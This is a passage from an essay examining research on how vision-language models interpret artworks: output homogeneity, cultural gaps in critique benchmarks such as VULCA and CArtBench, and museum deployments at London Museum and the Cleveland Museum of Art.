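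In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a question was above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Qwen, another Chinese developer, and 0.81 with GPT-4o, from the American developer OpenAI, so its answers were almost as similar to the American model's as to the other Chinese model's. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or text written by other models as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

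A similarity score of 0.8 looks high compared with answers to different questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains even against this baseline. But an average similarity of 0.71 between two models is about what answers with different ideas would produce.

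Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, which is closer to sorting explanations of paintings by interpretation. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the same exp(H), was 6.2 across all the answers, but only 1.86 among the 617 that gave exactly one metaphor. The rest offered several metaphors or none. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it exaggerates the general problem.

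Neither study has a human comparison. People have called time a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of human writers might repeat it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but dropped them because they suspected that most came from language models. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared people and models on standard creativity tests and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. This makes it hard to attribute all of the repetition to the questions. However, people taking creativity tests are trying to be original, which gallery visitors usually aren't.

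### Where in training the variety goes

Preference training does not appear to be the only cause of this repetition. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested four models at successive stages of training on the 100 Hivemind questions. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. Later stages increased the similarity only a little.

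They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 950 ordinary examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics. The model began to repeat certain comparisons for time, doubt and language, though none of the examples contained them. Adding one example of a topic's most common comparison raised it to between 48% and 92% of answers. One example of a deliberately odd comparison ("Time is a sandwich") had no effect, and the sandwich took five to seven copies to become common. Repetition also appeared without fine-tuning. The model's metaphors for time were normally varied, but 87% were rivers when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request.

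This suggests that the model learns its favourite interpretations in pretraining and that the role of helpful assistant brings them out. Adding one essay on the neglected reading of Namatjira to the fine-tuning examples might change nothing. However, a preliminary check found that frequency in the training text alone could not predict which comparisons would dominate, so gaps and imbalances in that text are only part of the explanation.

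Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, put more weight on the examples used later in training. They tested versions of one small model, Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories. The version fine-tuned on reasoning by only two other models lost 62% of its variety of meaning at that stage. The version fine-tuned on broader examples lost 38% at that stage and another 23 points in preference training. A third version skipped both stages and kept 93%. In the first two versions, the effective number of distinct answers (calculated here from how similar the texts were) fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

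The wording often became more varied as the meaning became less varied. In story writing, the score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who compared two chatbot explanations of a painting by their phrasing could easily miss that both give the same interpretation.

Some loss of variety seems common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the human or other texts they are supposed to match.

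### Tests on pictures and literature

Everything so far concerns general open questions without pictures. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) used cards from the party game Dixit, which show surreal scenes. A player gives a clue to one card and succeeds if some, but not all, of the other players can identify the card, so a good clue must allow more than one interpretation. The researchers took 350 rounds previously played by people and had six vision-language models write clues for the same cards. Two other models, first checked against human raters, rated the clues.

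Given only the rules, every model gave overly specific clues more often than people did. The worst model's clues identified a single card in 93% of rounds and the best model's in 28%, compared with 2% for the human players. For a picture of a cloaked figure in the snow, a person wrote "Let it go", after the song in *Frozen*, and one model wrote "A woman in a long blue cloak". Cultural references like that appeared in 43% of the human clues and 3.9% of the models'. Asking the models to think about the other players made their clues less specific but didn't add more cultural references.

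Each model's clues were also more alike than people's in features such as length and concreteness, partly because the models' instructions limited clues to three to six words. But the models differed a good deal from each other, and Kommers and colleagues found no single AI style. This is some evidence against a hivemind, though it concerns style more than ideas. It is also limited because the models were fairly small and had no criticism of the game cards to learn from.

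*Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* reports that, for real artworks, the three models it tested based deeper meanings on simple cues, such as the presence of an object, and on what those cues conventionally mean. Such a model would read every skull as a reminder of death, however the painter used it. The study covered emotions and their symbols and did not measure how often a model repeats a reading.

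Literary texts probably match the problem of choosing among interpretations more closely. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) found that models often settled on one interpretation when the passage allowed several. In one question, the word "drop" could mean sharing a backstory or leaving it out. Gemini's answer mentioned both meanings but rejected one, although the text allowed both.

### Whether the agreement reflects good evidence

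Models might agree because the evidence favours one answer. If a surviving contract names the patron of an altarpiece, every model should name the same patron, and variety would be a fault. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises models for treating open questions as settled, but accepts that they often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. An app that gave one visitor in ten the least supported reading, just to keep the effective number up, wouldn't help a visitor who asks only one question.

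Post-training reduces variety partly by removing mistakes, and Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this from real narrowing. On six tasks with checkable answers, they compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. Among correct answers, 83% of the loss of variety remained in a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained in a set of programming problems. Interpretations of Namatjira can't be checked against a list of correct answers, but specialists could rule out the readings that the evidence excludes and count how many of the rest a model ever gives.

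The objection is weaker where the evidence leaves a dispute open. If 60% of informed opinion supports a reading, a model can reasonably put it first. Giving only that reading in 83% or 100% of answers makes it look better supported than it is. A model could avoid this without randomness by giving every visitor the same answer with all three readings in it. A test that counted one reading per answer would show no variety, so a fair test also has to count the readings within each answer.

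Agreement between different chatbots also adds less support than it appears to. Ten historians who examined the documents separately and reached the same conclusion would be good evidence. Ten models trained on much the same web pages may only be repeating one source ten times. (Historians do this as well, as the long life of Vasari's list of artists suggests.)

Altering a work is one way to test whether a model bases its interpretation on the work or repeats a familiar one. The LALA questions include altered versions of well-known literary passages, and models sometimes missed the changes and gave the familiar interpretation. Researchers could run the same test on a famous painting by editing out the object on which the usual interpretation depends. If a model still gave that interpretation, it would not be basing it on the picture.

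## Measured differences between explanations of Western and non-Western art

If models interpret pictures mostly by repeating familiar texts, they should do better with Michelangelo than with a painter few people have written about. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*. They had 15 models critique 294 artworks from six traditions (Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian) and scored each critique against one by a specialist. Thirteen of the models scored higher on Western art than on Chinese art.

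By the paper's measure, the models wrote worse explanations of Chinese art than of Western art. The paper describes the models as favouring Western art, which is a little misleading because they were not asked which art they preferred.

### How VULCA scores a critique

The test takes its short name, VULCA, from the collection that supplied the artworks. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VULCA-BENCH*, describe how specialists in each tradition wrote critiques for this collection in Chinese and English, following a scheme of five levels. For each tradition, the researchers also listed the topics a critic might cover at each level, from 25 topics for Western art to 30 for Chinese art. These are a few of them:

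| Level | Chinese art | Western art |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visual perception | Negative space | Perspective |
| 2. Technical analysis | Texture strokes | Medium and materials |
| 3. Cultural symbolism | Unity of poetry and painting | Patronage |
| 4. Historical context | Dynastic style | The artist's biography |
| 5. Philosophical aesthetics | Spirit resonance | The sublime |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly description and levels 3 to 5 are mostly interpretation, although level 4 can include facts such as a date or a biography.

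Each model received a picture with its title, artist and culture, and instructions to write a critique in Chinese and English that covered all five levels. This produced 4,405 usable critiques. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, compared each one with the specialist's critique and gave it five marks from 1 to 5: for covering the levels, for fitting the culture, for depth of interpretation, for factual accuracy and for the quality of the writing. The average of the five marks is S. Yu and colleagues then adjusted S to bring it closer to human marks:

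**adjusted score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aS + b)))**

They chose a and b to fit human scores for 295 critiques. The formula keeps every score between 1 and 5 and doesn't change the critiques' ranking. On 155 other critiques, it reduced the average difference between the judge's score and the human score only slightly, from 0.454 to 0.446.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 4.27, and DeepSeek-VL2 scored lowest, at 3.01. The models differed least in writing quality and most in depth, so a weak model's critique may read almost as smoothly as a strong one's.

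The model's critique of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, by the Ming-dynasty painter Shen Zhou, for example, scored 2.45. In it, the composition is "reasonable", the brushwork "exquisite" and the overall artistic conception "profound", descriptions that could apply to thousands of Chinese landscapes. The specialist named particular brush techniques, explained the historical conventions behind the picture and connected it with principles of Chinese aesthetics.

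The model used the Chinese critics' term "artistic conception" and did not judge Shen Zhou by European standards, but it never connected the term with anything in the painting. A program that searched for Chinese critical terms would still give it credit for using the term. Yu and colleagues tried such a program and found almost no agreement between its topic counts and the judge's marks.

Models can do much better with Chinese art, and they can do badly with European art. A critique of a landscape album by Wang Jian scored 4.80, partly for identifying the "hemp-fiber strokes" in the rocks and the older tradition they belong to. A critique of *Springtime* by E. A. Hornel, which discussed colour and balance but not his membership of the Glasgow School, scored 3.35.

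A smaller test in *VULCA-BENCH* compared the levels directly, using 336 works and five models. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 89% of the topics at levels 1 and 2 but only 58% of those at levels 3 to 5. GPT-4o's coverage fell from 87% to 47%. The specialists' critiques also covered fewer topics at the higher levels, 70% to 89% compared with at least 93% at the lower ones, so the models' failings don't explain the whole drop.

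### The size of the gap

Critiques of Western works scored 0.39 points higher on average than critiques of Chinese works. Cohen's d, which divides the gap by the typical spread of the scores, was −0.74, negative because the researchers subtracted the Western average from the Chinese one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen critique of a Western work would score higher than a randomly chosen critique of a Chinese work about 70% of the time.

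The gap between scores for Western and Chinese art varied widely across models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.08 points lower on Chinese art, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.07 points higher. Western art had the highest average score of the six traditions, but the paper analyses only the gap with Chinese art in detail. None of the six traditions is African, Oceanic or Indigenous American.

Yu and colleagues made two checks. The first compared only landscapes, because Chinese painters produced a lot of them and they might be harder to write about than other subjects. The gap was almost the same, at 0.40 points, and the effect size grew to d = −0.93 because the landscape scores were less spread out. Yu and colleagues report that 54% of the Chinese works are landscapes, but their counts of critiques imply 20 of the 50 Chinese works and 27 of the 50 Western ones. That looks like a mix-up, though it doesn't affect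 the landscape-only comparison.

In the second check, the judge marked 50 of GPT-4o's critiques again without a label stating the culture. The gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61. The researchers conclude that the judge isn't biased against Chinese art, but this is a weak test because a critique of Shen Zhou that mentions the Ming dynasty and ink technique is obviously about Chinese art even without a label.

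### Reasons to doubt it

The paper's 95% interval for the gap, 0.34 to 0.44, is too narrow because it treats 15 critiques of the same painting as independent evidence. An interval that accounts for the choice of models runs from 0.23 to 0.58. Neither interval accounts for the choice of paintings, so another 50 Chinese works might give a different result.

The judge is a bigger worry because its scores differ from human scores by about 0.45 points on average, which is more than the gap between Western and Chinese art. Averaging over hundreds of critiques removes most random error, but it would not remove a consistent error against Chinese art. The judge's ranking of the 155 test critiques had a correlation of only 0.45 with the human ranking. The simplest check would be to calculate the gap from human scores alone, since people scored 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art.

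Other AI judges disagreed with Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes drastically. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two judges give identical scores. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 it was −0.50, which means that the critiques one judge scored high tended to be those the other scored low. The researchers attribute this to mismatched scales, but the correlation would not be negative if one judge were merely stricter. One of their three reasons for choosing Claude Opus 4.5 is its "consistent cultural gap direction". Choosing a judge partly because it consistently shows a gap, and then reporting that gap, is close to circular.

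The judging may also be stricter for Chinese art, because the specialists' critiques covered more of the philosophical topics for Chinese works than for any other tradition. The judge compares each model's critique with the specialist's, so an equally good critique could get a lower mark when the work is Chinese.

Titles may favour Western art too. "The Creation of Adam" identifies the picture's subject and links it to a huge amount of writing, while "Landscape Album" gives a model almost no information. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* gave three small models pictures without titles, and they misread well-known European paintings as well. One described Delacroix's painting of Medea, who is about to kill her children, as showing "maternal love and serenity", apparently because it recognised a woman holding a child and supplied the usual meaning. Another described a strong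 wind bending the trees in a Corot landscape, then mentioned a "gentle breeze" when asked about emotion.

Fame probably explains part of the gap. A critique of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* scored 4.95, 1.6 points higher than the critique of Hornel's *Springtime*. That difference is four times the gap between Western and Chinese art. The researchers picked these single examples to illustrate success and failure, but they did not match works by fame in the test. If fame is the main cause, the canon still matters a great deal because it largely determines which works are famous. But an obscure Scottish painter would then be at a disadvantage too, and a fair comparison would be between Hornel and a Chinese painter of similar standing.

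Specialists often disagree about how good an interpretation is. Pairs of them independently marked 299 critiques, and the researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.54 for coverage and writing but only 0.35 for cultural fit, depth and accuracy. This disagreement makes any single score unreliable, including Shen Zhou's 2.45. It is less of a problem for averages, because random disagreement is more likely to obscure a real gap than to create a false one.

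The five levels come from a method that Erwin Panofsky set out in a 1939 book on Renaissance art. It moves from recognising objects, to identifying conventional subjects, to interpreting what a work reveals about its culture. Yu and colleagues adapted the levels to each tradition, for example by including the Indian theory of *rasa*, or aesthetic emotions, at level 5. Still, a method that starts with recognising objects and builds toward a hidden meaning suits an altarpiece better than a tile with a geometric pattern. The Islamic topics at level 3 include epic stories, court life and gardens, which suit illustrated manuscripts. A model that analysed a tile as ornament might lose marks for depth.

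The mix of languages is unlikely to explain the Chinese result. The models had to write in both Chinese and English, so they could use Chinese critical terms directly, which should have helped them with Chinese art. Terms from Japanese, Persian or Sanskrit had to be expressed in Chinese or English. The collection is 54.5% Western, but this matters less because the test used between 46 and 50 works from each tradition.

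*On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a little support for a difference between Western and non-Western art. It tested GPT-4o on questions with known answers, so scoring needed no judge. GPT-4o matched style and period correctly for 67.9% of Western objects and 60.3% of Indian ones. On questions about which materials were available at the time, it scored 97.6% for Western objects and 85.3% for Indian ones. The test included only 84 Western objects, so the difference for style and period could easily be chance, but the difference for materials is harder to dismiss.

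Many of the models that VULCA tested probably write worse about Chinese art than about Western art. The figure of 0.39 is much less certain, and VULCA can't separate a weakness with Chinese art from a weakness with less famous art.

### Tests on Chinese art alone

*CARTBENCH* (2026), or CArtBench, tests models only on Chinese art, and in Chinese. Its largest task has 14,421 questions about 1,589 works from the Palace Museum in Beijing. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from the museum's catalogue, and an art expert who checked 1,000 of them found one mistake. Most types of question concern what is visible, such as the subject, the format or the technique. One type asks which period the style suggests. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

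| Model | Subject | Technique | Period from style | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88 | 89 | 56 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85 | 87 | 53 | 81 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 86 | 46 | 79 |
| GLM-4.5V | 59 | 62 | 29 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 52 | 31 | 48 |

The best model usually identified the object but got the period right only a little more than half the time. This matters because an explanation based on the wrong period will describe the wrong patrons, customs and ideas. But dating a work by style alone is also hard for people, and these results include no human score. GPT-4o also got the style and period wrong for about a third of the Western objects above, so the problem is not limited to Chinese art.

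Qwen3-VL-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat GPT-5-mini by 4.5 points overall and by 10 points on period. Extra training on Chinese material may well have helped. But Qwen3-VL-235B is a large model and GPT-5-mini is one of OpenAI's small ones, so the difference could just as easily come from size.

In the second task, models wrote appreciations of 86 works, divided into background, content, artistic characteristics and overall evaluation. A formula measured how closely each text resembled an expert's. Human writers scored 0.698 and the best model 0.261, about 37% of the human score. Resemblance to one expert's text is a poor measure of interpretation, though, because a well-supported reading scores lower if it differs from the expert's. The human texts also shared a surprising amount of wording with the expert's, considering that three people wrote them independently. The writers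 may have relied on the same catalogue, or appreciations of this kind may follow a standard pattern.

The models did better when three experts rated their texts directly than they did under the formula. Two Qwen models averaged 3.6 to 3.7 out of 5 for use of visible evidence, cultural appropriateness and depth, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.2 to 3.3. The experts flagged major factual errors in 5% to 9% of cases. They didn't rate the human texts on the same scale, so the size of the gap between the models and human writers remains unclear.

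The third task comes closest to testing whether a model can depart from the standard interpretation of a work. Specialists chose 25 works that are canonical in China, where students learn a conventional interpretation of each. The models had to write an "innovative appreciation" of each work. Three raters first rejected any text that misread the picture, got the period badly wrong, invented facts or contradicted widely accepted art history. They then scored the remaining texts for novelty, evidence and other qualities.

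Qwen3-VL-235B passed the first stage in 88% of ratings, GPT-5-mini in 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71%. The four models tested averaged between 3.3 and 3.5 for novelty, on a scale where 3 is a competent reading that goes beyond the obvious and 4 is a clearly distinctive one. They could therefore depart somewhat from textbook readings when asked. The test had no human comparison, and 25 works are too few to rank the models.

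The first stage sensibly rejects invented facts, but a rater could also use it to reject a serious challenge to the accepted view. Mitter, for example, contradicted what many art historians accepted when he argued that Gaganendranath Tagore's Cubism wasn't a failed imitation of Picasso. A test with this rule keeps models within the standard account of the Chinese canon, which is also a canonical narrative, though not the one centered on Greece and Paris.

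### The language of the question

AI models may explain an artwork less well in Spanish than in English, whatever the artwork. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Cross-Lingual Explanation of Artwork in Large-scale Vision Language Models*, using Wikipedia articles about artworks in ten languages. They asked models to explain, for example, the history of the *Mona Lisa*, and counted how many of the linked names and terms in the article also appeared in the answer.

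For 28 works with articles in all ten languages, Qwen-VL included 21.1% of these names and terms when it answered in English. When instructed in English to answer in another language, it included 12.1% in French and 10.8% in Spanish. Training the model further on English explanations reduced the Spanish figure to 4.3%. The model seems to have learned things in English that it couldn't use in other languages.

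These models are small and several generations old, and current ones handle other languages much better. The ten languages were also well-resourced. Eight were European, and none was Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. Counting names is also a poor measure of interpretation, because an answer could mention Leonardo, Florence and the Louvre without addressing what the picture means.

One might expect a question in Chinese to bring out a more Chinese view. The evidence for this is mixed, and most of it concerns photographs and everyday scenes:

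- *See It from My Perspective* (2024) compared models' scores on Western and East Asian pictures. On household photographs, one model's Western scores were 7% higher than its East Asian ones when the prompts were in English, and 19% higher when they were in Chinese. Another model's advantage barely changed. On art, one model still did better with Western works when it worked in Chinese (0.288 against 0.242).
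- *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) started from psychological research in which East Asian people describe the background of a scene in more detail. The models did the reverse, mentioning 10.1 objects on average in Chinese and 10.9 in English.
- *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found more framing in line with the state's position when it asked models to narrate what was happening in a picture instead of describing it. The increase was largest for prompts in Chinese and for models from Chinese developers.

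The last study is the most relevant to art, because the framing increased when the question called for interpretation. A similar increase seems plausible for a political poster or a painting of a disputed historical event, but there is much less reason to expect one for a Song landscape.

### Exam questions about the canon

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026), in *EduArt*, tested 12 models on art history questions that teachers and examiners wrote for schools. Of the 871 questions, 668 are in Italian and come from exercises on Renaissance painting, the centre of the canonical narrative. The other 203 are in English and come from the American Advanced Placement exam, a college-level test for high-school students.

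Five models answered at least 94% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly, but some of them did far worse in other formats. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 94.6% on multiple choice to 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a list of options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice but only 6.2% on finding wrong words in a passage. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% on that task and had the best average across the seven formats, 82.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 80.0%.

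Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it are different abilities, which fits the earlier finding that models store more facts than they can recall. But some of the drop may be due more to the answer format than to art history, because the models had to return every answer in a strict computer-readable structure. It is hard to believe that a model could choose the right answer 94% of the time but notice almost no mistakes in a paragraph on the same subject.

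Asking models to justify their answers in two to four sentences didn't reliably help. All three Claude models improved, by up to 2.6 points, but every GPT and Gemini model got worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 12.8 points. An app that asks a model to explain its answer may therefore change that answer, sometimes for the worse.

After adjusting for format, pictures and model, the odds of a correct answer in Italian were 0.46 times the odds in English. At that ratio, a model that gets 95% right in English would get about 90% right in Italian. All the Italian questions concern Renaissance painting and come from one publisher, so the gap may be due to harder questions rather than the language. In that case, the models had more difficulty with the canonical subject.

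EduArt can't show whether models know Western art better than other art. The American course covers several continents, so its 203 answers could be split by tradition, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for each tradition.

### Newer models

The newest models VULCA tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Its widest gap came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old. CArtBench mostly used smaller or older models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. EduArt's models are the most recent, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released newer generations by December 2026.

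The gap may well have shrunk since. Among OpenAI's models, it was 1.08 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.54 for GPT-4o (on the 50 critiques in the label check), and it had disappeared in GPT-5.2. If other companies' models improved in the same way, an average over 15 models of mixed quality overstates the gap for people using current models. However, CArtBench suggests slower progress on at least one skill, identifying the period of Chinese works. Accuracy was 53% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and only 56% for the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-235B.

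A free museum app may run on a small, cheap model, so results for weak models remain relevant after better ones come out.

### Whether the scores identify a framework

These scores bear mainly on the claim about quality, one of the four claims about AI and the canon. VULCA's "coverage" score measures how many of the five levels a critique addresses, not how often a model brings up a tradition unprompted. The researchers chose the artworks, so models had no chance to leave out a tradition such as Korea's. The scores also don't measure variety, because they compare each answer with an expert's text or an answer key, not with other answers.

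VULCA's score for cultural fit comes closest to measuring which framework an explanation uses. GPT-5-mini averaged 2.98 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.26. But a low score doesn't show what the model wrote in place of culturally appropriate ideas. The model may have repeated the canonical narrative, for example by comparing a Chinese landscape with Monet, or it may have written empty praise, as it did with Shen Zhou.

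The errors in *VULCA-BENCH* are more informative, though the paper gives examples rather than counts. Some models confused two non-Western traditions, Persian and Mughal miniatures. Others made a mistake entirely within European art, applying the seventeenth-century idea of *vanitas*, the still life as a reminder of death, to sixteenth-century still lifes of luxury goods. Neither error involves judging a work by its distance from European modernism.

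Sorting VULCA's 4,405 critiques by framework would not be enough either, because the prompt told the models which culture each work came from and required all five levels. The critiques would therefore follow Panofsky's scheme whatever the models did by default. A better test would leave out the culture and ask a plain question. The study of state-aligned framing shows that the answers could be sorted, since two AI judges applied fixed criteria to thousands of answers in that study. For *Farewell at Jingjiang*, the criteria could include whether the answer explains the picture through Ming customs of parting, through brush and ink, or through a comparison with European landscape painting.

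## When the museum supplies the text

In most of those tests, the models had a picture, perhaps a title, and what they had learned in training. Many museum guides also give the model the museum's own writing. This should help most with works that few others have written about, because the model's training would have covered them least. It also means that visitors largely get the museum's own explanation.

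### How retrieval works

London Museum added a chat assistant called Clio to its website in July 2025. Thomas, in *London Museum's Conversational Search*, explains how the museum built it. The method is retrieval: a program fetches passages from a chosen collection of texts and gives them to the model to answer from. It goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone asks anything, an embedding model from OpenAI converts the museum's object records, stories and blog posts into long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
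2. When a visitor types a question, the program converts the question into a list as well.
3. An index compares the question's list with the stored ones and scores how alike they are.
4. The program puts the best-matching texts into a prompt, along with the question and the museum's instructions, such as "Use British spelling".
5. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes the answer.

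A common score for step 3 is cosine similarity. To calculate it, we multiply the two lists number by number, add up the results, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) are very similar, with a score of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

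Suppose an art museum used such a system, and a visitor asked why Namatjira put so much detail near the edges of a watercolour. If the museum's texts include an essay with Burn and Stephen's argument, the system will probably retrieve it, and the visitor will learn that this detail is an Aboriginal element. If the museum has only a 1950s label about how well he had mastered Western art, the model has to base its answer on that. It may have learned about the whole dispute in training, but it is instructed to keep to the museum's text.

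### Fewer inventions and one default reading

Retrieval should reduce invented facts, because the model can copy a date from the record instead of recalling it. Thomas gives no error rate for London Museum, so it is unclear how much retrieval reduces them there. The Museum of Modern Art in New York had mixed results when it loaded 1,689 pages from five exhibition catalogues into NotebookLM, a Google tool for asking questions about one's own documents. According to Google Arts & Culture's *Exploring AI Opportunities for Writing and Museum Publications*, some answers were too general and others unreliable, especially when a question involved counting, such as how many artists a catalogue mentions. A program that retrieves a few passages is poorly suited to counting things across a whole book. London Museum sends visitors with such questions to its ordinary search.

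Retrieval also adds its own mistakes. Clio's index treated "Trish Thomas" and "Thomas Trish" as two different people, and the museum's database has names in both orders. An art museum with the same problem might have more trouble with Chinese and Japanese artists, because Western catalogues don't always put their names in the same order.

The larger change is to the default reading, because the same question, asked on its own, normally fetches the same passages every time. Thomas (2025), in *Introducing our conversational search agent*, tells users that Clio's answers vary, partly because the program takes their earlier questions into account. But if the museum has written only one interpretation of a work, rewording it doesn't produce a second. In the earlier Namatjira example, having only one interpretation would reduce the effective number of readings from 2.5 to about 1, whatever effect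 post-training had. The number could instead rise if the museum had published all three readings and the program fetched all of them.

Clio leaves out anything that other people have written, which the museum presents as an advantage because it keeps the answers credible. This does help when a visitor asks for the date of a coin, but a visitor who asks about a disputed painting may never learn that there is a dispute.

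The model's own habits remain even when the museum supplies the text. Thomas warns that if someone asks for the best object in the collection, the answer won't necessarily represent the museum's views. No record settles that question, so the model presumably relies on its training. The same could happen during an ordinary explanation, when the record gives only a title and a date and the visitor wants to know why the work matters.

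### Cleveland's 68,000 descriptions

The Cleveland Museum of Art has used AI to describe its entire collection, and it controls the text by giving the model rules. According to its *Making Art Accessible to All*, the museum began writing a style guide in 2023 with Prime Access Consulting, an accessibility firm led by disabled experts, so that blind and low-vision visitors could get a description of every object. Staff wrote some descriptions by hand, starting with highlights and a broader range of objects. They then shelved the project for more than a year because the AI models of the time couldn't follow the guide.

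In 2025 they resumed the work with Google's Gemini, giving it the guide's rules and some of the human-written descriptions as examples. Google helped pay for the remaining descriptions. By spring 2026, the main image of each of the museum's more than 68,000 objects had a description.

The guide limits each description to 75 words and requires complete sentences that a general audience can understand. A description may include only what the image shows, such as the medium, shapes, colours and where things are. It may not interpret the work's emotion or meaning or add outside context, because curators provide interpretation and context elsewhere on the page. Visitors see a notice on AI-generated descriptions. Staff can replace these with their own text, which the software prevents AI from overwriting.

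A description that follows these rules can't repeat the canonical narrative, because it can't discuss influence, progress or the importance of Paris. It could still favour some traditions more subtly. "Angel" and "halo" would probably pass as plain words for visible things, though a viewer needs some knowledge of Christian art to use them. A Buddha's raised palm is a gesture of reassurance, but most of a general audience in Ohio won't know that, so the description may stop at "a raised hand". The same rule would then preserve a little of the European picture's meaning but not the meaning of the Buddha's gesture. This is only a guess about how the rule works in practice, but the descriptions are public, so anyone could check it.

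The museum argues that using one guide for everything minimises bias and makes lapses easier to notice. This does make departures from the guide easier to notice, but a slant in the guide itself, or in the examples, would spread to tens of thousands of objects.

The ban on interpretation also applies only to these descriptions. The Cleveland Museum of Art's *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility* describes Talk to the Art, a gallery exhibit where visitors ask an artwork questions and AI tools write its replies. When a child asked one work why it had wings, the reply began, "My wings remind us that history flies swiftly". This reply interprets the work, and is harder to argue with than a label because it comes in the artwork's voice.

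An earlier project shows how a museum's records can determine which art gets explained at all. An artist in residence at Google gave Gemini data from Cleveland's collection for a set of one-minute guides. Google Arts & Culture's *One Minute Guides, with Cleveland Museum of Art* (2024) reports that the process prioritized art movements with plenty of source data. This is a sensible way to avoid invented facts, but it also passes on old cataloguing habits, because the movements that curators have written most about get the guides.

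### Whether the quality check treats traditions equally

Before a Cleveland description goes online, a program uses a model to convert the text and the image into comparable lists of numbers, then calculates their cosine similarity. Descriptions that reach a set threshold go straight onto the website, and staff review the rest.

Such a check could treat traditions unequally if its model was trained on many more captioned pictures of some than of others. It might give lower scores to accurate descriptions of objects from the less represented traditions, and might also be worse at telling those descriptions from wrong ones. In the following example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.25 and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03.

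| | Average score | Published without review |
|---|---|---|
| European painting, accurate description | 0.31 | 98% |
| European painting, wrong description | 0.22 | 16% |
| Yoruba carving, accurate description | 0.28 | 84% |
| Yoruba carving, wrong description | 0.25 | 50% |

In this example, staff review more of the accurate Yoruba descriptions, which only takes extra time. The more serious problem is that half of the wrong descriptions get through and misrepresent the carvings. Vague text is a further problem, because "a carved wooden figure with a large head" matches many carvings fairly well, and a similarity score may not penalise it for leaving out everything distinctive.

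There is no public evidence on whether this happens at Cleveland. The museum's account doesn't include a threshold, a failure rate or a breakdown by department. Automatic scores can differ between departments, as they did at the Metropolitan Museum under the filter for attractive pictures, but that filter measured attractiveness rather than how well the words matched the picture.

This would be fairly easy to check. Cleveland's public data feed marks which descriptions are AI-generated, so specialists could take 200 of these from each department and count the mistakes. If the error rate were about the same for Italian altarpieces and African carvings, that would mostly resolve the concern.

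The museum promises in its AI policy that humans will review all public-facing outputs. But it publishes descriptions directly once they pass an automatic check, which is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the museum counts its work on the prompts and samples as the review.

### Reviewing the most popular works first

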